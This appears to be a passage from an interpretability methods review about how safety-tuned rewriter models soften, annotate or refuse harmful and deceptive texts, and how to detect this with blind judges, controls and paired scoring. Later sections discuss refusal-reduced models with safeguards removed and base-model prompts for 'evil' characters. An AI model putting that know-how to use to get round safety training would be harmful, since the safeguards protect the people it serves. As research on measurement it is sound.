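The choice between averaging over tokens and using the last token also changes how far disclaimers turn a direction. Suppose every token of the warning lies 2 units along w and the other tokens lie at 0. Averaging then gives d = 0.5, while the last token gives d = 2. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.4 in both cases, the cosine with u is 0.79 for the average and 0.31 for the last token.

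A last-token reading may still partly reflect the lie. As *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains, the model computes the last token's activation from everything before it, so researchers often treat that activation as a summary of the text. Experiments would have to show how much of a lie remains in the summary after 20 tokens of warning, and the answer may vary by layer and model.

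Switching to averages also dilutes any signal that appears in only a few tokens, especially in longer texts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the activations for paired claims differed only at the final token. The averaged difference was therefore the last-token difference divided by the length of the claim. When the researchers removed this scaling, the share of claims that one probe classified as true on one dataset fell from 66% to 55%. A warning makes the text longer, so it can change scores in this way even if its content has no effect on them.

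For some concepts, measuring at the last token also works better than averaging over tokens or taking the maximum. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), it separated held-out texts significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never did significantly worse. Directions fitted at the last token transferred poorly when used to score every token. So a researcher who finds warnings in a dataset and wants to switch to averaging would need to refit the direction.

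If the warning comes at the end, a researcher can avoid its effect by reading only the activations of the rewrite itself, either at its last token or averaged over the first 60 tokens. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so those activations are the same with or without the warning. An opening warning can affect the activations of every later token, so the researcher has to delete it and run the text through the model again. In both cases, the text may still be softer than its source.

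### Whether disclaimers have their own direction

The formula treats a disclaimer as a separate component, w. The best evidence that models represent something like this separately comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025). *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers after which a chat model begins its reply.

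Models usually refuse harmful instructions, so harmfulness and refusal are hard to separate in ordinary data. Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the model's activations grouped by harmfulness, with accepted harmful instructions close to refused harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. Zhao and colleagues also computed one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only around 0.1, according to their conference slides.

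They then tested whether the two directions have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly," while adding the refusal direction left it at "No."

The second result is harder to interpret than the first. A reader commenting on the researchers' summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that "No" also counted as a refusal word in this test, so the answer would stay "No" whether the refusal direction left the model's judgment unchanged or pushed the model toward that word. The researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by triggering refusal words. In their slides, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly"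 to "No," which fits this reading. *HARC* (2026), a later paper on safety training, also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

These experiments make a separate w plausible, but they concern how a model responds to an instruction. In a rewritten dataset, the model under study reads a disclaimer that another model wrote and may not be about to refuse anything. Harmfulness and deception are also different concepts.

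The vectors in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) are closer to the rewriting case because the refusal is in the text. The researchers attached each of 100 refusal sentences to each of 100 harmless instructions, making 10,000 texts. They made another 10,000 with sentences of compliance and subtracted the means to get a refusal vector. Both sets used the same instructions, so only the attached sentences could produce a difference. A dataset in which the deceptive texts end in disclaimers and the honest ones don't would accidentally create the same kind of contrast.

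There may also be more than one such direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) computes one vector for refusing and another for the difference between refusals with and without an explanation. If these vectors represent different things, "I shouldn't write this" and "This would mislead the customer" could move activations in different directions, and w would be the average of the two.

Exact orthogonality matters less than the size of the disclaimer effect. If w had a cosine of 0.1 with u, the cosine in the worst case above would be 0.39 instead of 0.31, and with a cosine of −0.1 it would be 0.22, so the measured direction is badly damaged in all three cases.

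### Three tests with paraphrased text

Haller and colleagues found that typos and machine translation weakened the signal, so a drop in scores after rewording doesn't necessarily come from a cautious rewriter.

Three studies used paraphrases. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five open models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and looked for a direction that separated their activations. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) computed vectors that suppress facts a model has memorized. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for internal features that accompany personality traits.

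| Study | Paraphrased text | Rewriter | Check on meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfaghari | 106 quiz questions, reworded in three ways | Not named | None reported | AUROC of 0.52–0.59, against at least 0.9997 on the original questions |
| Turani and colleagues | Texts about fictional authors, used to compute the vectors | Not named | None reported | Vectors still worked, but less strongly |
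| Zhang and colleagues | 500 pairs of reactions for each of five traits | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Instruction to keep the trait; no separate check reported | All five features passed the original threshold |

Zolfaghari's drop is by far the largest, but sanitizing probably didn't cause it. The paraphrases changed only the questions, which come from a benchmark about common misconceptions, so the rewriter had no lie to soften. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is tied to the phrasing of the questions.

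Other results in the same study also make that conclusion doubtful. The probes transferred well to exam questions on subjects such as philosophy and college physics, with an AUROC of 0.91 for the smallest model and above 0.99 for the rest. A direction that still works when the topic changes completely shouldn't fail because a few words in a question are different. The kind of paraphrase also made almost no difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.587 after word substitutions and 0.579 after translation into another language and back.

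A change in the setup could explain all of this. Zolfaghari reports that the paraphrase test used adapters (small sets of added weights that hold the new training) whose settings may differ from those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was no longer available. In a control experiment, probes could distinguish two adapters almost perfectly even when both were trained on unrelated material, so a mismatch could matter a great deal. To test this explanation, the study would need a score for the original questions with the adapters from the paraphrase test, which is missing.

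In the study by Turani and colleagues, vectors had a weaker effect when they came from paraphrased text, but paraphrasing the questions put to the model made no difference. The method rescales each vector to a standard length before using it, so a vector that was only shorter would have worked about as well as before. The vectors from paraphrased text must therefore have pointed in a different direction. Caution about harm is again unlikely to be the reason, since the texts describe invented authors. The model had memorized particular texts, and a paraphrase may have matched that memory less closely.

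Of the three, only Zhang and colleagues name their rewriter, and their material gave it slightly more reason to tone something down. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each trait, they picked one feature and counted how many of the 500 high-trait reactions and 500 low-trait reactions activated it. A feature passed if the two counts differed by at least 80.

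| Trait | Difference in counts, original text | Difference in counts, paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 |
| Openness | 132 | 95 |

All five traits passed, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features capture the meaning of each one. But the pass mark of 80 hides a 45% fall in the difference for neuroticism. Softening is a possible cause, because neuroticism has the darkest material of the five, including panic, anger and hopelessness.

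Softening can explain only part of the fall. The number of highly neurotic reactions that activated the feature dropped from 322 to 252, as it would if the rewriter had made them calmer. But the number of calm reactions that activated it rose from 48 to 101, which toning down distress wouldn't cause. The counts could also miss some softening, because every reaction that activates the feature counts the same, whether mild or extreme.

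## How to detect that a concept has been weakened

We can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' counts whether the paraphrased reactions became less neurotic, because the study reports no separate score for the texts. To find out, a researcher has to measure the texts apart from the activations. The five steps below, taken in order, cover most of the failures described so far. No one appears to have published the whole sequence for an activation dataset, but researchers have tested most of the steps on other tasks.

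| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count refusals by topic and by strength of the source | Missing texts, and a remaining set that is milder or covers different topics | Any fault in the texts that came back |
| 2. Flag added comment | Warnings and moral remarks | Softening without comment |
| 3. Score source and rewrite blind on the same graded scale | Softening and most reframing | A change in the kind of harm that leaves its strength the same |
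| 4. Read the pairs with the largest falls | Scoring errors, lost context, reframing | Small losses spread over many texts |
| 5. Repeat with a second rewriter | Faults peculiar to one model | Caution that both models share |

### Refusals and added comment

To detect refusals, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a 2026 study of models that edit social media posts, used a judge model to decide whether each output could itself be a post. The researchers ran the judge twice on each output and counted a refusal if either run classified it as one. They found that this worked better than searching for keywords. In the backup example, the judge would decide whether the output could be a message from the assistant to the customer. It should then not mistake a lie such as "I'm sorry, but I can't open that document" for a refusal, especially if it is also given the source text.

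Partial answers are the hardest to classify. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a trained classifier and phrase matching with human labels on responses to 450 prompts. Where all three annotators agreed, the classifier gave the same label on 96.3% of responses and phrase matching on 90.0%. On the full set, including responses the annotators disagreed about, the classifier matched the majority label on only 89.5%. Many of the difficult responses partly complied, as a softened or annotated rewrite does.

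A judge can also overcount refusals. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that a small judge model had labeled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a real answer. Most of the errors came from models that wrote long, hedged responses. In a rewriting job, the same mistake would count softened texts as missing, so someone should read a sample of the supposed refusals before trusting the count.

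The researcher then splits the count by topic and by the strength of the source, because the overall rate doesn't show which texts are missing. The researcher does the same for the harmless half of the dataset.

Commentary the model adds needs its own flag, because a sensible definition of refusal may exclude it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. That rule is right for checking whether a model provided harmful material, but it would leave every such disclaimer in an activation dataset. The question about social media posts would also miss this commentary, since a post can moralize.

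*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) treats a whole response as a refusal if it contains any of a list of phrases, including "could be used for" and "violates safety guidelines." Searching for stock phrases is a useful way to find texts to check, but a match is a poor reason to delete one. A judge that sees both the source and the rewrite can instead list everything the rewrite added. This should catch a warning added mid-sentence, but the judge may miss a change from "is secure" to "should be secure."

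### Scoring source and rewrite

In the third step, a judge grades concept strength from 0 to 100. The researcher writes a scale with examples at several points, shuffles the sources and rewrites together, and has the judge grade them one at a time without knowing which are rewrites. For a deceptive text, the judge also needs the context that makes it a lie, such as the assistant's notes about the backup.

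An LLM judge's accuracy depends partly on its rating scale and prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 120 judge designs, built from ten models, with human ratings of toxicity and sentiment, converting every score to a 1–7 scale. Fine scales such as 0–100 gave an average error of 0.44 points per sentence, compared with 0.55 for seven-step scales. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by 0.31 points, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Longer prompts with worked examples reduced the average bias for toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12.

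Single scores are much less dependable than averages. For toxicity, 83% of the judge designs had an average error above 0.5 points per sentence, or about 8 points on a 100-point scale. An 8-point fall in one pair is therefore weak evidence of weakening, but an average fall of 8 points over 200 pairs would be hard to explain as random error.

The judge should rescore the sources when it scores the rewrites, even if the sources already have scores. Suppose a researcher chose sources that the judge had scored 80 or more. Some of them reached 80 only because the judge happened to score them high that time, and these would score lower on average the second time even if the text were unchanged. Comparing new scores for the rewrites with old scores for the sources would make this drop look like softening.

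The scale also has to specify how to treat reports of harm. A judge prompt in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) classifies as safe text that quotes or reports an insult without endorsing it. A similar rule for deception would give the reframed backup message a low score. The prompt also classifies brief, mild put-downs as safe. That suits a yes-or-no label, but a graded scale should score a mild insult above zero, or partly softened text will look the same as harmless text.

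### Pass marks and paired differences

Interpretability researchers often score texts before computing a direction, but they usually just compare the score with a threshold. For example, the persona-vector method (Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the difference of means between responses prompted to show a trait and responses prompted to show its opposite. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows Chen and colleagues in keeping a response only if a judge gives it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) keeps responses to the trait prompts that score above 50 and responses to the opposite prompts that score below 50.

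When Lu and colleagues extended their work on the Assistant Axis from characters to 240 traits, they kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, produced scores at least 50 points apart. Their judge could also answer "REFUSAL," so that a response declining the question wouldn't be scored 0.

These rules make sense for newly generated text, which has no source to compare it with. A researcher who applied them to rewrites would miss a lot of softening. In the table, the honest half of each contrastive pair scores 5 for deception, and in the last column a rewrite may score at most 15 points below its source.

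| Source | Rewrite | Pass mark of 50 | At least 50 above the honest text | At most 15 below the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 93 | Pass | Pass (88) | Pass (2) |
| 95 | 55 | Pass | Pass (50) | Fail (40) |
| 52 | 48 | Fail | Fail (43) | Pass (4) |

Only the difference between the source's score and the rewrite's score measures how much the rewriter changed the text. The pass mark accepts a rewrite that scored 40 points below its source and rejects a faithful rewrite of a mild lie. The rule based on Lu and colleagues' threshold produces the same results here because it compares a deceptive text with an honest one.

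The 15-point limit is arbitrary. A researcher could instead choose a limit by having the judge grade some texts twice and seeing how far apart the two scores usually are. Reporting the average fall in score before deleting the pairs that fail would also be useful, because if the rewriter softens the strongest texts most, deleting those pairs leaves a milder dataset, just as refusals do.

### The control arm

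Even a reliable fall in score may be ordinary drift, so the researcher also needs a control group of equally intense but harmless texts, reworded by the same model. Here are invented results for 200 harmful texts and 200 enthusiastic ones, with the enthusiastic texts graded for enthusiasm.

| | Source | Rewrite | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 82 | 58 | 24 |
| Enthusiastic texts | 80 | 75 | 5 |
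| Difference | | | 19 |

Ordinary drift therefore accounts for 5 of the 24 points, and the subject matter accounts for the other 19. Safety tuning is a likely reason for those 19, but this comparison can't establish that. A model might also write threats badly because its training data contained fewer of them.

The 19-point estimate is more precise when the two groups are larger. If individual falls have a standard deviation of 15 points, 200 pairs per group give a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 22. With 20 pairs per group, it would be about 10 to 28.

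*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar control in an experiment on decision-making. The paper studies Protection Mode, a pattern in which models sometimes attend to a person or animal in little danger before saving an object that is about to be damaged. In one test, a model had correctly stated which side faced the greater harm, and the researchers edited that statement before asking the model to choose. The model helped the side at greater risk 97.1% of the time with the original statement and 81.5% with the judgment removed. The control, a paraphrase that kept the judgment, also lowered the rate, to 91.4%. Rewording alone therefore accounted for 5.7 points of the 15.6-point drop, and losing the judgment accounted for the other 9.9.

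The comparison depends on how well the two groups match. They should start with similar scores, because a text that scores 90 can drop further than one that scores 40. They should also have similar lengths, formats and levels of formality, and go through the same rewriter with the same instruction and settings. If the rewriter refuses many of the harmful texts and none of the enthusiastic ones, the remaining texts may no longer match, so the researcher should compare the starting scores of the pairs that remain.

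Grammatical person is easy to overlook. Yue and Vance found that models mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of non-toxic news comments without the word and 51% of those that used it, or a related word, at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku even flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article," but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you."

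Threats usually address their victim, and a formal rewrite may drop the "you." The judge's score could then fall even though the threat is just as serious. If the enthusiastic texts are product reviews, which rarely address anyone, their scores won't fall in the same way, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the difference to subject matter. Fan letters would be a better match because they also address someone. A researcher can also test for the problem by changing only the pronouns and scoring the texts again. When Yue and Vance did this, it removed two-thirds of a false trend that the bias had created in their data.

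Five points of enthusiasm may still not equal 5 points of deception. The researcher could rate both groups on the deception scale by using harmless lies as the control, such as those of a friend hiding a surprise party. But a model trained to be honest might soften those lies too, and the comparison would then underestimate the model's caution. Running both controls would give a range of estimates.

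### Reading the pairs and changing the rewriter

Someone should then read each original beside its rewrite for the pairs whose scores fell most. Some of these rewrites will have reframed the text or removed the context of a lie, and others will be faithful rewrites that the judge scored wrongly. Sorting by size brings the judge's worst errors to the top, so the largest falls will overstate the real change on average. Scoring the same texts again gives a fairer estimate.

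The sample should also include the pairs whose scores rose most, because some of those rewrites may be caricatures. It should include a few pairs whose scores didn't change, because the kind of deception can change while the score stays the same.

In the last step, a model from another developer rewrites the same texts under the same instruction, and the same judge scores them. Models can differ a lot. In tests by Yi and colleagues, Qwen3-Max's role-play score was 0.65 lower for egoists than for flawed but good characters, while the score of DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning was 0.24 lower. Since both scores fell, similar results from two models may mean that both weakened the text.

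A second rewriter also helps to explain a drop in activation scores. Suppose the first model's reworded lies lose 20 points of concept strength and score low on the direction, while the second model's lose 2 points and score as high as the originals. Softening then probably explains the first set's low scores. If both sets kept their strength but scored low, the direction probably depends on the old wording.

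### The paraphrase check in the Protection Mode study

Li and colleagues also tested whether their main results depended on the wording of the questions, and their check on the paraphrases is a good example to follow. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded each of their 285 prompts once. Its instructions listed what had to stay the same, including the people, animals and objects involved, their physical state, all numbers and the order of the two options. The instructions also prohibited adding hazards, conclusions about risk or moral rules, which a cautious model might do.

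Two judge models from other developers, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then compared each paraphrase with its original without seeing each other's verdicts. Each judge answered separate questions about whether the meaning was the same, whether the constraints survived, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had changed substantially. The last question matters because a rewriter can keep a concept intact by changing almost nothing, which would make the paraphrase useless as a test. A paraphrase had to pass all four questions with both judges, and 262 did. The researchers also read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no change in meaning.

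They didn't repair rejected paraphrases or use the tested models' answers to decide which paraphrases to keep. They then ran the accepted prompts on four models and found no statistically reliable change in behavior. For one model, however, the interval ran from a fall of 22 percentage points to a rise of 10, so a sizable effect is still possible.

For a harmful dataset, this check would need a graded score. A judge might well accept "most files should be fine" as having the same meaning as "all your files are safe," especially if it can only answer yes or no. The prompts were also about wet dogs and cameras, so the rewriter had little to soften. No faults were found in the 50 texts that were read, but if those were a random sample, about 5% of the 262 could still have been faulty.

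### Embedding similarity

A quicker check is to compare embeddings of the original and the rewrite. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and a cosine near 1 means the two texts are similar overall. This catches refusals and off-topic rewrites, but it's a weak test of whether a harmful concept survived.

*LLM in the Loop* provides some evidence from a trial on ParaDetox, an older detoxification dataset. The researchers had GPT-4o mini judge whether each civil version kept the meaning of the toxic original, and compared its verdicts with a cosine threshold of 0.70. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

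κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.55 for meaning and 0.72 for toxicity, where the researchers compared the model's verdicts with a toxicity classifier's. If each check had passed 80% of the texts, two unrelated checks would have agreed on 68% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.55 would then mean agreement on about 86% of the texts, and 0.72 would mean 91%. On meaning, the threshold and the judge would therefore have disagreed on roughly one text in seven. These figures can't show which of the two was wrong, because the researchers compared automatic checks only with each other, not with human judgments.

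The same study shows the weakness more directly in another result. The researchers trained a smaller model to detoxify text, once on the human-written version of the dataset and once on GPT-4o mini's version. A classifier rated 96% and 98% of the outputs as non-toxic, respectively, but their average cosine similarity to the toxic originals was 0.85 and 0.70. The texts remained fairly similar because they were still about the same things.

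A slur or a "might" should have little effect on an embedding of the whole text, since it is a small part of a sentence. A toxicity classifier measures the right property but can be inaccurate when grading how toxic a text is. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that two popular classifiers underrated toxicity by 0.82 and 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while the model judges were off by 0.16 on average. A toxicity classifier also wouldn't detect that a polite lie had been rewritten as a polite truth.

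### Faults in the judge

A model that grades its own work, as GPT-4o mini did in *LLM in the Loop*, may favor it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this bias on tasks where a program can verify the answer, such as following an instruction to use no commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass an output that broke a rule if they had written it themselves. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overrate its own outputs as those of unrelated models. That ratio compares two small error rates, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct.

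The bias extended to models from the same family. It was also much stronger when a judge compared two outputs than when it graded each separately, which is another reason to score sources and rewrites one at a time. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Hiding model names does little to stop judge models from favoring their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges favored their own answers even when the names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. Blind scoring is still worthwhile because it hides which text is the source, but the judge should come from a different model family than the rewriter.

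These studies measured opinions about quality, so their relevance to concept strength is an inference. A judge has no obvious reason to give its own text a high deception score, since such a score isn't praise. The greater danger may be that a model misses the same distinctions when it grades as when it writes. If it treats "should be fine" as equivalent to "are safe" when it writes, it may do the same when it grades.

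Safety tuning could also make a judge overrate mild harm, but the evidence is mixed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges gave toxicity ratings close to the human average. In Yue and Vance's data, Haiku called 22% of comments toxic, while the human majority called only 7.6% toxic. The first study used graded scales and model-written sentences, and left out the most toxic ones to protect the raters. The second used real comments and four answer options, so mildly rude comments could easily be misclassified.

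A judge's scoring errors distort the measured softening only if they differ between the source and the rewrite, because equal errors cancel when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. Suppose people would score a lie at 90 and its softened rewrite at 40, a drop of 50. A judge that is too sensitive to mild deception might score them at 92 and 65, a drop of only 27, and the results would miss nearly half of the softening.

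Yue and Vance prove a general version of this point for yes-or-no labels. Errors that are equally common in both groups shrink the difference between them, while errors that are more common in one group can create a difference or reverse it. These distortions can occur even when a labeler closely agrees with people overall. In the news comments they studied, human labels showed toxicity falling by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply. They calculate that a labeler with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65. So before relying on a judge, a researcher should have people grade some sources and rewrites, and check that the judge finds the same drops in score from source to rewrite, not just similar scores overall.

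Topic and style can also cause uneven errors in harm scores. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that political themes were most strongly linked to false alarms about toxicity, and named safety tuning as one plausible contributor. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) examined whether apologies and offers of other help sway models that judge safety, and concluded that these judges aren't robust to superficial features. A rewrite that opens with an apology might therefore get a lower harm score than its content deserves, so it helps to score it again without the apology.

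A judge may also fail to grade a text, as Sonnet 5.5 did with some of Yue and Vance's comments. Li and colleagues excluded any paraphrase that received an invalid verdict, which was reasonable for their harmless prompts. With harmful texts, the same rule could remove the strongest ones. The researcher should count missing scores by source strength, as with refusals, and have another judge or a person grade those texts.

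Averaging the scores of several judge models is better than relying on one, because some models rate too high and others too low. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three different models reduced the average deviation from human toxicity scores by 35%. Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, such as the one Yue and Vance found, where all seven models they tested were too quick to flag "you."

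### Why the direction can't check its own test

The rewrites are meant to test whether scores on a deception direction can be trusted. Even if a researcher already has such a direction, a low score on it therefore can't replace the judge as the reason for discarding a rewrite.

Suppose a rewriter produces 100 faithful rewrites of lies, but the direction meant to detect lies responds to the reassuring tone of the originals. Sixty rewrites keep that tone and score high. The other 40 lose it and score low, so the direction misses 40% of the lies. If the researcher discards those 40 as "weakened," the direction detects every remaining lie and appears perfectly robust. The scores would be the same if the direction were sound and the 40 rewrites really had been weakened.

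The same problem arises when the rewrites are meant to build a new direction. Filtering them with the old direction keeps the texts that share its mistakes, so the new direction will tend to have the same mistakes. A second direction computed from the same original texts is no better as a filter, since it probably reflects the same tone.

A judge that reads the text can also make mistakes, and it may respond to the same reassuring tone, but people can check its scores without referring to the activations. The one safe use of the direction's scores at this stage is to choose which pairs to read first, as long as the decision to keep or discard a pair depends only on the texts.

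## Base models and models with less refusal training as rewriters

If a model keeps weakening the text it rewrites, a researcher can switch to one that has had less training in avoiding harmful text. There are three main options. A base model has had no safety tuning. A refusal-reduced model is an open-weight model that third parties have altered or retrained so that it seldom refuses. A helpful-only model follows instructions like an ordinary assistant, but its developer has left out or removed the training to decline harmful requests, usually to test what the model can do.

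| | Base model | Refusal-reduced model | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Seldom refuses, but may not do the task | Seldom refuses | Meant never to refuse |
| Fidelity | Uneven, so many outputs have to go | Good in one study of neutral rewrites, worse in one of toxic rewrites | Apparently unmeasured for rewriting |
| Control | Mostly through examples | Ordinary instructions | Ordinary instructions |
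| Access | Anyone, for models with public weights | Anyone, by download or paid service | The developer and people it approves |

No one seems to have compared all three on the same rewriting task. The evidence comes from separate studies, most of which asked models to write new text or to change how toxic a text was.

### Rewriting as text continuation

A base model treats an instruction as the start of a document. Given "Make this message more formal: All your files are safe," it might continue with a second exercise, as if the line came from a workbook. To get a rewrite, the researcher has to build a document in which a rewrite is the natural next piece of text. A list of finished examples works well:

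| Original | Formal version |
|---|---|
| "Your parcel left this morning." | "We can confirm that your parcel was dispatched this morning." |
| "Nobody else has complained about the noise." | "We have received no other complaints regarding the noise." |
| "All your files are safe." | (the model continues from here) |

The model continues the pattern, probably with something like "We can confirm that all of your files are safe." The researcher then cuts the output at the end of the line, because the model would otherwise generate a fourth original.

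An instruction such as "keep the meaning and add nothing" has much less effect on a base model, so the examples in the prompt have to demonstrate it. The model also copies other patterns in the examples. If most of the formal versions open with "We can confirm," most of the rewrites will too. If the examples are all mild, the model may write a mild version of a strong text. The prompt should therefore include originals of different strengths, each with an equally strong rewrite, and someone has to write or check those rewrites by hand. If a lie depends on context, the prompt also needs notes explaining that context, and every example needs its own notes.

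The pretraining experiment by Maini and colleagues showed that base models can also learn to avoid harm. Newer base models may have been trained on a lot of text written by cautious assistants, so researchers should measure their rewrites as they would any other model's.

### Evil characters from a base model

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent example of an activation dataset from base models. To find when directions for character traits first appear during training, the researchers computed directions for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), rudeness and humor at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The models generated new text instead of rewording existing text, so the study shows how to get harmful text out of a base model but not how faithfully such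 a model rewrites.

Earlier researchers had produced the texts by instructing a chat model to be evil and asking it questions. A base model won't reliably follow that instruction, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced it with a third-person description of a character called Alex, who has a "chillingly clear intent: to cause harm." They rewrote each question as the start of a sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside," and had the model finish it. A contrasting description presented Alex as kind and ethical.

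Gemini 2.5 Pro, a safety-tuned model, converted the original instructions and questions into this format, which meant rewriting text about a harmful concept. The printed description of Alex is certainly not mild, since he treats other people's suffering as his only goal and enjoys the pain he causes. But the paper doesn't report how the new descriptions compare in strength with the original instructions, so this example is the only evidence available.

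For each trait, the model wrote 100 continuations from 20 situations and five versions of the description. As in the persona-vector method described earlier, a judge filtered them for trait and coherence before the researchers computed the direction. The filter removes more continuations than it would with a chat model, because a base model often drifts off topic or fails to express the trait. The share of responses that express the trait, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues call the pass rate, generally rose during pretraining, but directions from points with a low pass rate could steer the model as strongly as later ones. A low pass rate therefore adds computing time but does not necessarily make the direction less effective.

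The directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still worked on the finished chat model. The researchers also applied the same pretraining vectors to versions of OLMo from after each later training stage. Training on example conversations reduced the effect of the rudeness vector but not of the evil one. The evil and sycophancy vectors lost much of their effect only at preference training, and the final stage changed little more.

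This fits two results from earlier sections. Jun and colleagues saw fidelity to immoral characters fall by nearly half at preference training, and Zahraei and colleagues saw summaries start to reverse false claims at the same stage. Together they suggest a fourth option, using a version of an open model from just before preference training. Such a model already follows instructions, so the researcher would keep most of the control that a base model lacks. However, no one appears to have tested one as a rewriter, and the example conversations it learned from may include refusals.

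### Different formats, different kinds of evil

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tried two other ways of getting evil text from the base model. In the dialogue format, the model wrote Alex's next line in short everyday conversations. In the narration format, the model continued a neutral scenario as a story. In both, examples earlier in the text showed what sort of character Alex was.

| Format | Pairs that passed the filter | Pairs needed for 100 usable ones |
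|---|---|---|
| Description | 72% | 139 |
| Narration | 28% | 357 |
| Dialogue | 14% | 714 |

Each format gave a direction that made the model more evil, usually in the other two formats as well. But the cosine between any two of these directions was below 0.5, which means they were more than 60° apart. Changing the judge from GPT-4.1-mini to DeepSeek-V4-Flash made far less difference, with cosines of at least 0.93 between the two directions for the same format. Noise may account for part of the gap between formats, because the dialogue direction rests on only about 14 pairs if each format started from 100, as in the main experiment.

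The kinds of evil also differed by format. The researchers steered the model with each vector and sorted the evil responses by motive, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister. Harm as a means to an end was the most common motive with every vector. The description vector produced more attacks out of wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little cruelty for pleasure.

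Researchers often reword texts to change their format, so this result is a warning for rewriting too. If a researcher has a model turn dialogues into stories and the direction changes, the rewriter may have weakened the concept, or the new format may have emphasized a different aspect of it. A graded score for "evil" wouldn't distinguish a spiteful character from a greedy one if both scored 80, so the researcher would need to label the motive as well.

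Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that leading models routinely refused to write the evil example stories for the narration format, so they drafted the stories with a refusal-reduced version of Llama-3-8B. They still had to filter the drafts and rewrite them by hand to ensure quality.

### Neutral rewrites from refusal-reduced models

People who have a model's weights can remove most of its refusals, and some share or sell the result. The altered models can be recent. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports on a startup called Abliteration that sells a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and the startup launched its version on August 31. The research on refusal-reduced rewriters uses much older models.

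*LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation?* (2024) gave an encouraging early result. Moskovskiy, Pletenev and Panchenko had Llama 3 write civil versions of 19,744 toxic posts from ParaDetox, where people had already written civil versions. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, each with and without its refusals removed. They then trained a small model, BART, to detoxify text on each set of pairs and compared the results. This measures how useful the rewrites are as training data and only indirectly how good each one is.

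Each output from a trained model was scored for lack of toxicity, similarity to the source and fluency. The model's joint score is the product of these three scores, averaged over all outputs. For example, an output that scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.85 would have a product of 0.46. The table gives the joint score for the rewrites that Llama wrote after seeing ten examples.

| Who wrote the civil versions | Joint score, automatic | Joint score, human ratings |
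|---|---|---|
| People | 0.444 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3 8B, unmodified | 0.437 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal-reduced | 0.438 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 70B, unmodified | 0.462 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3 70B, refusal-reduced | 0.434 | 0.762 |

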